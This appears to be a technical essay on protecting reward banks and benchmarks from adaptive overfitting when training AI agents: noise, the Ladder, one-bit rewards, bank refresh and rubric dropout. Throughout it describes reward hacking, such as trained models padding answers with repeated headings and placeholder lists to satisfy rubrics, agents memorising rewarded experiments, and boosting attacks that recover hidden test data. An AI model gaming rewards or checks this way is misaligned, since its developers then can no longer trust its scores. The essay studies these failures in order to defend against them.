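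### Random subsets as a source of noise

The developer can also get noise by scoring each policy on a few randomly chosen rivals. Blanc (2023), in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, proves that this protects the data without any added noise, provided each answer is short. If answer *t* uses *w*ₜ of the *n* cases and has *r*ₜ possible values, the total information that the answers reveal about the sample is at most:

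$$\frac{4\sum_t w_t\,(r_t - 1)}{n}$$

In the toy bank, the scorer could pick one rival at random and report only whether the policy separated it from the standard theory. With 1,000 rivals, each answer reveals at most 0.004 units of information, so 16,000 answers reveal at most 64. A standard result turns this into a limit on the average inflation of the final score:

$$\sqrt{\frac{64}{2 \times 1{,}000}} \approx 0.18$$

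Simply counting 16,000 one-bit answers would give no guarantee for this bank. The limit is about 0.02 for 10,000 rivals but 0.89 for 200, so small banks remain unprotected.

Each answer is very noisy, so measuring one policy's score with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 100 answers. At that rate, 16,000 answers can evaluate about 160 policies. The scorer must also conceal which rival it picked. Ordinary reinforcement learning breaks this condition if the agent reads the rival's description, because the update then connects the description to the reward. The method is therefore better suited to a search that submits finished policies and gets back only their scores.

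### Rounding and the Ladder

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt analyse the rounding used by Kaggle, a competition site that published scores to five decimal places. A boosting attack that makes *k* random submissions against a test set of *n* cases inflates the score by order √(*k*/*n*), even if each published score is off by up to 1/√*n*. For a bank of 100 rivals, 1/√*n* is 0.1, so rounding every score to the nearest tenth wouldn't stop the attack.

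The Ladder itself combines rounding with a rule about when to publish a new score:

1. The developer chooses a step size, such as 0.05, and the program keeps the best published score.
2. The program scores each new submission on the hidden cases.
3. If the new score beats the published one by more than the step size, the program rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step and publishes it.
4. Otherwise, it returns the old published score.

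If the published score is 0.60, submissions that score 0.63 and 0.20 both get back 0.60. A submission that scores 0.67 gets back 0.65.

The Ladder stops the boosting attack because random submissions rarely set records. Of 1,000 independent submissions, about 500 would score above one half, but only about seven would beat every earlier one, even without a minimum step. The attacker therefore has a handful of useful submissions to combine instead of hundreds. In Blum and Hardt's simulation with 4,000 scored labels, the Ladder's result stayed within the error expected from picking the best of many random submissions, but Kaggle's method gave a badly inflated score.

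The guarantee covers only the best score so far. The error in that score is at most of order (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), whatever strategy the analyst uses, and no method can do better than order (log *k*/*n*)^(1/2). The margins are wide for realistic banks. Even with the best step size, the proof's method of counting possible sequences of published scores gives 95% margins after 1,000 submissions of about ±0.80 for 100 rivals, ±0.36 for 1,000 and ±0.16 for 10,000.

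Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step automatically from the variation between the new submission's results and the previous best's. Suppose two policies get different results on 20 of 100 rivals. The new one would have to win 13 of those 20 to set a record, which happens by luck about 13% of the time. This is a mild requirement, and Blum and Hardt describe the test as a heuristic. When they applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition, the rankings hardly changed, so the restriction did little harm to honest competitors.

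Running several agents in parallel weakens the protection if each has its own Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that keeping the error within ε across *M* separate accounts requires a sample of order *M*/ε³, ignoring logarithms. A developer with 16 agents should therefore have them share one published record.

### Does the restriction need to be random?

Rounding and the Ladder are deterministic, so the same bank and submissions always produce the same answers. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) proves that against an analyst with unlimited computing power, any deterministic method that tries to estimate every score fails after roughly *n* questions, up to a logarithmic factor, while randomised methods can answer about *n*².

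Their simplest attack applies to methods, including rounding, whose answers depend only on a submission's results on the sampled cases. The attacker lists every possible sample, simulates the method on each, and looks for a submission that would get different answers on different samples. Each actual answer rules out at least a tenth of the samples still on the list, until only the true sample remains. The attacker can then write a policy tailored to that sample.

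The proof requires about 7,200 questions for a bank of 100 rivals from a population of 2,000, fewer than the 16,000 rewards in the training run described earlier. But the attacker would also have to simulate 2,000¹⁰⁰ possible banks, which no real agent could do. Cohen and colleagues show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, a deterministic method can answer about *n*² questions from analysts with realistic computing power. It extracts a few random bits from the sample and stretches them into many random-looking ones.

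The lower limit doesn't apply to the Ladder because the Ladder doesn't estimate every submission's score. An agent that scores 0.20 learns only that it hasn't set a record. Plain rounding reports every score, so the limit still applies to it.

### What a single bit hides

With a one-bit reward, if the best score so far is 0.65, attempts that score 0.64 and 0.31 both get "no". The agent can't tell that the first attempt was close, and after a "yes" it doesn't learn how large the improvement was.

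Losing the full score may not matter much for a search, since Bertran and colleagues' agents did about as well with one-bit rewards. Their guarantee depends more on the number of improvements than on the number of submissions. In a bank of 1,000 rivals, the 95% margin after seven improvements is ±0.11 with 50 submissions and ±0.17 with 16,000. With 50 improvements in 16,000 submissions, it is ±0.41. The limit on improvements can become a problem because their method sets no minimum size for an improvement. A gain of one rival in 1,000 uses up one of the seven just as a large gain would.

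Reinforcement learning needs a different pattern of answers. The algorithm that Kriz and colleagues used learns by comparing rewards within a group of proposals. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that for yes-or-no rewards, the size of the resulting update is proportional to:

$$\frac{\sqrt{k\,(G - k)}}{G}$$

Here *G* is the number of attempts in the group, and *k* is the number that earned the reward. The update is largest when half the attempts succeed, and zero when all succeed or all fail. On a large collection of maths problems with known success rates, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight attempts would produce no update.

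For example, eight proposed experiments might have expected gains between 0.05 and 0.45 bits. If the developer rewards only gains above 0.5 bits, all eight receive zero reward and the agent learns nothing from them, though the best experiment is nine times as informative as the worst. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 bits would reward some of the eight and not others, but the difference in reward between gains of 0.24 and 0.26 bits would be as large as between gains of 0.05 and 0.45 bits.

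The one-bit guarantee is strong when the answer is nearly always "no", but group training works best when "yes" and "no" are equally common. The table shows this for groups of eight independent attempts.

| Chance of "yes" | Groups that teach nothing | Average information per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 1.00 bit |
| 10% | 43% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | 92% | 0.08 bits |

Some training methods discard unanimous groups and sample again. If 1% of attempts succeed, the developer would need about 13 groups, or just over 100 scored experiments, to get one usable update. Larger groups also help, but they require a similar number of experiments. According to Bay and Yearick, a group needs 69 attempts to provide 95% of the learning signal of a very large group if the model solves the problem 5% of the time, and 11 attempts if it solves the problem half the time.

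A developer could avoid unanimous groups by always rewarding the better half of each group. That would keep the learning signal, but each group would again reveal which experiments suit this particular bank. A thousand such updates are very different from a search that makes 50 submissions and stops after seven improvements.

### Comparing the restrictions

| Restriction | Information released | Learning signal kept | Guarantee |
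|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on each reward | The exact expected reward, given enough repetition | The same on average, but slower | None without a limit on releases |
| Clipping and noise on each update | A limited amount about each case | 45% to 90% of the gain in Zhao and colleagues' tests | Differential privacy, if cases don't share statistics |
| Rounding | A coarse score every time | Differences larger than the rounding step | Weak, because the boosting attack still works |
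| The Ladder | A new score only after a clear record | Enough for a search, little for group training | Covers the best score so far |
| One bit per submission, few improvements | Which submissions set records | Enough for a search, little for group training | Useful with about 1,000 rivals or more |
| One bit per proposal in training | Up to one bit each time | Good when successes and failures are mixed | None for realistic banks after thousands of updates |

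Noise and short answers protect against different things. A one-bit answer could reveal whether a particular theory is in the bank, which differential privacy forbids, while a differentially private answer can be long if no single theory affects it much. Dwork and colleagues show that a developer can use both and still get a guarantee for the whole procedure. They measure the factor by which each answer can raise the probability of any particular dataset, and the logarithms of these factors add up across steps. A developer could therefore train with clipped and noisy updates, use one-bit answers to choose between saved versions, and count both against the same limit.

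### Should the agent learn which rivals it separated?

These restrictions do little if the developer also reports which rivals each experiment separated. In the toy bank, one such report gives the agent the right choice for all 50 rivals. With only an exact overall score, the agent could find the right choices by changing one at a time, which would take about 50 submissions. With the Ladder and a step size of 0.05, the agent would usually learn nothing from changing one choice, because that moves the score by only 0.02.

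Attacks on real benchmarks also suggest that withholding score details reduces the risk of overfitting but does not remove it. In Allouah and Duchi's attacks, the 90th-percentile gap between reused and held-out scores, averaged over the four benchmarks, was about twice as large when the attacker could see scores for separate tasks as when it saw only new overall records. Almost half the runs with only overall records still produced a false winner.

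But the agent could also learn something useful from the details. In the example of the dying plants, moving some plants to good soil earns 1 bit because it separates infections from soil problems. Another experiment might earn the same 1 bit by separating the fungus and salty soil from the virus and lack of iron. An agent that receives only the number can't tell that the two experiments together identify the cause. It would have to discover this by trying them in sequence, perhaps many times, while a report of which hypotheses each experiment separated would show it immediately.

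A developer could give the agent detailed reports on invented practice hypotheses and only restricted scores on published ones. The agent could then learn why an experiment succeeds without seeing the bank's answers. This would work only if the invented hypotheses resemble real theories closely enough for what the agent learns to transfer. If they differ from one another only in simple ways, the agent may learn to separate simple hypotheses but gain little that helps with harder theories.

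## When should the bank be refreshed, and with what?

A developer should replace the rivals in a bank when the agent's score on them has risen well above its score on unused rivals. The developer should choose which to remove at random, because removing only those the agent can already separate distorts every later score. Refreshing the bank on a fixed schedule is simpler, but doesn't account for how many rewards the agent has received from it. A strict limit on reward releases would need more rivals than any literature can supply. The evidence comes from benchmarks, rubrics and learned reward models rather than hypothesis banks.

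### A date, a budget or a measured gap

*EsoLang-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of programming problems in deliberately obscure languages, plans to add at least 40 new private problems every six months, starting on 1 November 2026, and to re-run every listed model on the old and new problems together. It will publish overall accuracy and the kinds of error, but never which private problems a model solved. A fixed schedule suits the risk it is meant to address, that problems leak into the training data of new models over time. But overfitting to reward depends on how much a hypothesis bank is used, and a bank may sit idle for six months or give 16,000 rewards in a few days.

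A budget sets how many times the bank can be used before it is refreshed. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that tests each new version of a model and tells its developers only whether it passed. After an agreed number of tests, such as 32, the system alerts the developers that they need a new test set. They can then use the old one freely, since it no longer has to stay hidden. For a margin of ±0.05 at 99.99% confidence, 32 tests require 6,279 labelled examples. At the two seconds per label that Renggli and colleagues assume, one person could label them all in under four hours, but scientific hypotheses take much longer to write.

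The remaining option is to replace the bank when a measured gap shows overfitting. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) describes a system in which developers can study a validation set as closely as they like while a test set stays hidden. After each change, the system reports roughly how far the two scores differ, and a large difference means that the validation set needs replacing. The test set also becomes less reliable with use, though more slowly, and needs replacing when the system can no longer guarantee its accuracy. The same division would work for hypotheses. The bank that supplies rewards would be replaced when the gap grew too large, and the hidden bank used to measure the gap would be replaced when its budget ran out.

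### What 23 releases would buy

The one-bit bound derived earlier allows only 23 releases from a bank of 1,000 independent rivals at ±0.1 and 95% confidence. An update that compares 16 proposals uses 16 releases, even if each reward is a single bit. The remaining seven are too few for another update, so the developer would have to replace the whole bank after every update, which would take a million rivals over a run of 1,000 updates.

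Frequent replacement doesn't even reduce the number of rivals needed, since a single bank of about 555,000 could give all 16,000 rewards. Each extra bit requires the same number of rivals in one bank or many, but every separate bank also needs about 185 of its own before it can give any reliable score. Using a new set for every reward, the baseline that Hubis and colleagues try to improve on, would take about 10.7 million rivals.

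Under a looser rule, the developer could check every 50 updates whether the agent's score on the training bank exceeds its score on a hidden bank by more than 0.1, after correcting for difficulty, and replace the training bank if it does. A run of 1,000 updates would then involve 20 yes-or-no checks, which is within the 23 that a hidden bank of 1,000 hypotheses can support.

This rule gives no guarantee about the training bank's score, which may be badly inflated between checks. It also reacts only after the agent has started to overfit. With small banks it will be unreliable, because the two scores often differ by chance, and the developer may then replace a good bank or keep one that the agent has overfit.

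Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues (2018), in *The Everlasting Database*, show what a rigorous version of a measured rule would require. Like Thresholdout, their program checks whether two sets of data agree, but it buys new data as soon as they disagree or the number of answers reaches a limit. Each new dataset is three times as large as the last. The cost of *M* questions grows only with log *M* if they are fixed in advance, and is at most about √*M* if they depend on earlier answers. For answers accurate to ±0.1 with 95% confidence, however, the program needs about 15,800 cases to start and 47,300 for the first replacement.

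### Where new rivals can come from

| Source | Cost | Independence from the old bank | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly published hypotheses | Low to collect, higher to turn into exact predictions | Partial, since authors respond to earlier theories | Slow supply, many variants of popular theories |
| Experts writing to order | Probably hundreds of dollars each or more | Partial, since experts know the same literature | Minor variants if the pay is per hypothesis |
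| Systematic variations of known mechanisms | Almost nothing once a program exists | Low | Near-duplicates |
| Another language model | Low | Uncertain, since it may have read the same literature | Vague or easily separated rivals |

Benchmark maintainers often rely on new material. According to *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), LiveBench and LiveCodeBench collect recently released questions and programming problems, and AntiLeak-Bench builds questions from new facts about the world. *Uncheatable Eval* tests how well models predict text and regularly adds new text. New theories are likewise useful because a model can't have read a theory published after its training data ended. The difficulty is supply, since a field that produces ten precise theories a year would take a decade to fill a bank of 100.

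Experts can write new hypotheses faster than a field publishes them, but they are expensive. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPQA, a set of 448 expert-written science questions, cost more than $120,000, or about $268 per question. At that price, a bank of 1,000 hypotheses would cost $268,000, and replacing it after each of 1,000 updates would cost $268 million. A hypothesis that can predict the outcome of any proposed experiment would probably cost more than a multiple-choice question.

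Variations are easy to produce, but they may not change enough. Sun, Wang and colleagues tested 20 ways of altering existing benchmark questions, including paraphrasing, translation and writing new questions modelled on the old. They trained ten models on the original questions and assessed each method's fidelity and resistance. *Fidelity* is high if an untrained model gets the same questions right before and after the alteration. *Resistance* is high if training on the originals doesn't change which altered questions a model gets right. Leaving a benchmark unchanged gives perfect fidelity, while replacing a maths test with a history test may give high resistance but very low fidelity. None of the 20 methods was significantly more resistant than no change on all five benchmarks, and none did well on both measures.

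They checked individual questions because an overall score can hide the problem. If a model answers questions 1 and 2 of five correctly before the test is altered and questions 4 and 5 afterwards, its accuracy is 40% both times, but its results on four of the five questions have changed. The altered test may therefore measure something different from the original.

Changing a growth rate in a theory about fertiliser may likewise leave the old experiments just as effective, while changing the mechanism may produce a theory that no scientist would defend. A developer can check for weak variations by replaying the old bank's best experiments against the new rivals, without running the agent. If those experiments get nearly as much reward as before, and more than they get against unrelated rivals, the refresh has changed little.

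A second language model can write less mechanical variations, but it may need another model to look for gaps in them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found such gaps in scoring criteria written by models. For example, an answer that correctly named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia could get full marks, because the rubric checked only the capital. In their method, one agent writes a bad answer that satisfies every criterion, a judge confirms the fault, and another agent repairs the rubric, keeping the criteria from overlapping. After up to seven rounds, the rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go.

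For a bank, the attacking agent could look for experiments that earn a high reward without testing any scientific claim, such as the fertiliser experiment at 4 degrees. The repairing agent would then rewrite the faulty predictions. This would remove exploitable details, but both agents could still overlook drought if the literature they learned from omits it.

### Keeping part of the old bank

Replacing every rival makes scores hard to compare over time. If an agent scores 0.60 in January and again in June, after a refresh, it may have made no progress, or it may have improved while the rivals got harder. If 50 of the 200 rivals are the same in both months, the developer can compare scores on those 50. A rise from 0.60 to 0.70 on them would suggest that the agent improved and the new rivals are harder.

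The comparison is fair only if the core is never used to reward the agent. Otherwise the core's rivals survive every refresh and influence the agent for longer than any others, so the rise in score could come from memorising them. A core used only for measurement still becomes less reliable, because information about it leaks each time the developer uses its score to decide which agent to keep. A core of 50 also gives little evidence about small changes. A rise from 0.60 to 0.70 means five more successes. Even if the agent lost none of its earlier successes, five changes that were equally likely to be gains or losses would all be gains one time in 32.

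The developer could retire part of the core at each refresh and use the rest to link successive periods, but the linking errors would accumulate. If each link has an independent error of 0.03, nine links have a combined error of 0.09. *EsoLang-Bench*'s plan to re-run every model avoids this. A developer who saves old agents can score all of them on the new rivals before using any rival to compute rewards, which gives a direct comparison without a core.

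Another option is to add new rivals without removing any. *Adaptive Data Analysis for Growing Data* (2024) gives guarantees for a dataset that grows while an analyst is using it, as a literature does, and these can become tighter as the data accumulate. But the agent is still rewarded against the old rivals, so adding new ones only dilutes the overfitting. If the score on 100 old rivals is 0.30 too high, adding 100 fresh ones leaves the combined score 0.15 too high.

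### Replacing only what the agent has mastered

Replacing only the rivals that the agent already separates leaves a biased sample, even though the agent has little left to learn from them. In the toy bank of 50, where every policy chooses the right experiment half the time in the long run, an agent separates about 25 rivals by luck. If the developer replaces those 25 and keeps the rest, the same agent will separate about half of the new ones and none of the old, for a score of 0.25. After another such refresh, it will score about 0.125. Its true score is still 0.50, so the transfer gap is negative, and this bias could hide real overfitting.

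Faulty rivals also accumulate. Suppose 2% of the rivals from some source are impossible to separate, perhaps because two entries describe the same theory, and the agent separates 90% of the others. The faulty ones never leave the bank and each refresh adds more, so after ten refreshes they make up about 18% of the bank.

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses a similar practice for classifiers. In each round, people find cases that the current model gets wrong and add them to the data, and developers train a new model on the mixture. The final answer is a majority vote of all the models. Suppose each model may be wrong on at most a fraction ε of its own mixture, say 10%. Half of the second mixture consists of the first model's mistakes, so the second model is wrong on at most 20% of those. The two models are therefore wrong together on at most 2% of the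 original cases. With a third model to break ties, the vote's error falls from order ε to order ε².

Shirali and colleagues prove that the error can stay above ε²/8 however many rounds follow, because later models can repeat earlier mistakes. Once the mixture contains the original cases and nine sets of mistakes in equal shares, a model can fail on one entire set and still be within its 10% error limit. If some cases have random labels, those cases can come to make up a large part of the mixture, much as the faulty rivals do above.

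In the simulations on images and pairs of sentences, the error stopped falling before it reached zero, although zero was attainable. A more complex design, with three groups of three rounds, lowers the error to order ε³. The theory ignores sampling error, so it doesn't describe adaptive overfitting, but it shows that choosing new cases based on the model's failures can hold back learning even with unlimited data. An agent may forget sooner than these models if its bank no longer contains the rivals it has mastered, because the models' mixtures keep the original cases.

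### Has renewal reduced overfitting?

The case for renewing benchmarks rests mostly on evidence that they become less reliable with use. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) argues that this happens even when researchers act in good faith, because they keep the methods that suit a popular benchmark. It recommends holding back some test items. Leaked questions add to the problem. In tests on 20 benchmarks, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some base models, which haven't been further trained for particular tasks, could reproduce complete test questions and answers. Giving no credit for those questions lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. *Uncheatable Eval* notes that inflated scores don't always change the order of a leaderboard. A lower score on a renewed benchmark doesn't prove that the renewal removed overfitting, since the new questions may be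 harder.

Controlled comparisons are more informative. CoinRun agents did best with new levels in every episode. In Huang and Xiao's paired sessions, new seeds clearly helped one of three models. Neither study tested occasionally refreshing a fixed set.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) comes closer. It studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a *reward model* learns to predict which answers people prefer and then supplies the reward. Over four rounds, the researchers collected new preferences on the latest model's answers, retrained the reward model and trained the language model again. A much larger reward model supplied the preferences in place of people and measured the true quality of the answers.

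The gap between reward and true quality tended to shrink with each round, but most methods gained little after the third round, and a small gap remained after the fourth. Training the reward model on the old and new preferences together worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the language model from its original version in each round was reliable, whereas language models that carried over what they had learned often failed to recover from early overfitting.

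This suggests that a new bank may not undo the habits an agent learned from the old one, and that restarting from the untrained model is safer than continuing to train the current one. The advice to combine old and new data is harder to apply to a hypothesis bank. In Wolf and colleagues' study, more preferences made the reward model more accurate, whereas the agent has already learned to exploit the old rivals in a bank.

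### Drawing a random subset at every step

A developer without new rivals could use a different random part of the same bank for each update. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested this idea on rubrics. They trained language models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to answer medical and science questions, using rubrics averaging about 30 criteria. GPT-4o-mini judged which criteria an answer met. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, each scored the model on a separate benchmark.

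Without dropout, the training judge's and the stronger judge's scores both rose at first. In medicine, the stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak by step 600. This pattern couldn't arise just because the stronger judge was too strict by a constant amount, since the two scores would then still rise and fall together. Late in training, many answers consisted of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria about structure but added little content.

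With dropout, the program removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step and used the same remaining criteria to score all 16 answers to a question. The table gives the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600.

| Model size | Subject | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
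| 4 billion | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Peak scores were similar with and without dropout, so the benefit came from a slower decline. With 50% dropout, the largest science model still lost 16.4 points from its peak. The difference persisted when Yang and colleagues continued training the largest models for two passes through the data. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria on which the answers differed most did worse still, at 27.0.

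The medical results are weak evidence because nearly every figure comes from a single training run. Yang and colleagues repeated only the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout, and the second run scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, no better than without dropout. The science gains for the largest model are more than twice the 3.1-point difference between those two runs.

### Why it might help, and whether it would help a bank

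Randomly removing criteria doesn't change which answers earn the most on average, and such noise usually only delays overfitting. Yang and colleagues suggest that dropout slows some habits more than others. Suppose one answer leads its group by four points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of four criteria. With 50% dropout, both leads average two points, but the first disappears half the time and the second only one time in 16.

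The training algorithm strengthens this effect because it rescales the rewards within each group, so a small lead can count as much as a large one. If half the answers in a group are ahead on one criterion and equal otherwise, dropout halves their average influence on the model, but if they are ahead on four criteria, their influence falls by only 6%. Dropout therefore changes the average update even though it only rescales the average reward. Yang and colleagues regard their explanation as an intuition, and their experiments don't isolate it.

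With rival hypotheses, dropout would change even the average reward, because expected information gain isn't a sum of separate scores. Experiment A splits the bank of eight rivals four against four, which gives 1 bit. It gives 0.89 bits on average when scored against a random four of them. An experiment that singles out one rival loses proportionally more, falling from 0.54 to 0.41 bits. Dropout might therefore discourage an agent from exploiting an arbitrary cut-off in one rival's code.

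Dropout would have to remove similar rivals together. Kriz and colleagues' list contains twelve tigers, and if each entry independently has a 50% chance of removal, all twelve disappear in about one of every 4,000 updates. Removing them as a block would raise that to half of updates. Yang and colleagues dropped similarly worded criteria as blocks and reported gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout. But in the one setting they repeated, the better of the two ordinary runs beat both block runs.

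Dropout would not help against an agent that has memorised experiments A, B and C. Those experiments distinguish all eight rival hypotheses from one another, so they also distinguish any four of them, and the agent would earn the maximum reward on every subset the developer could draw.
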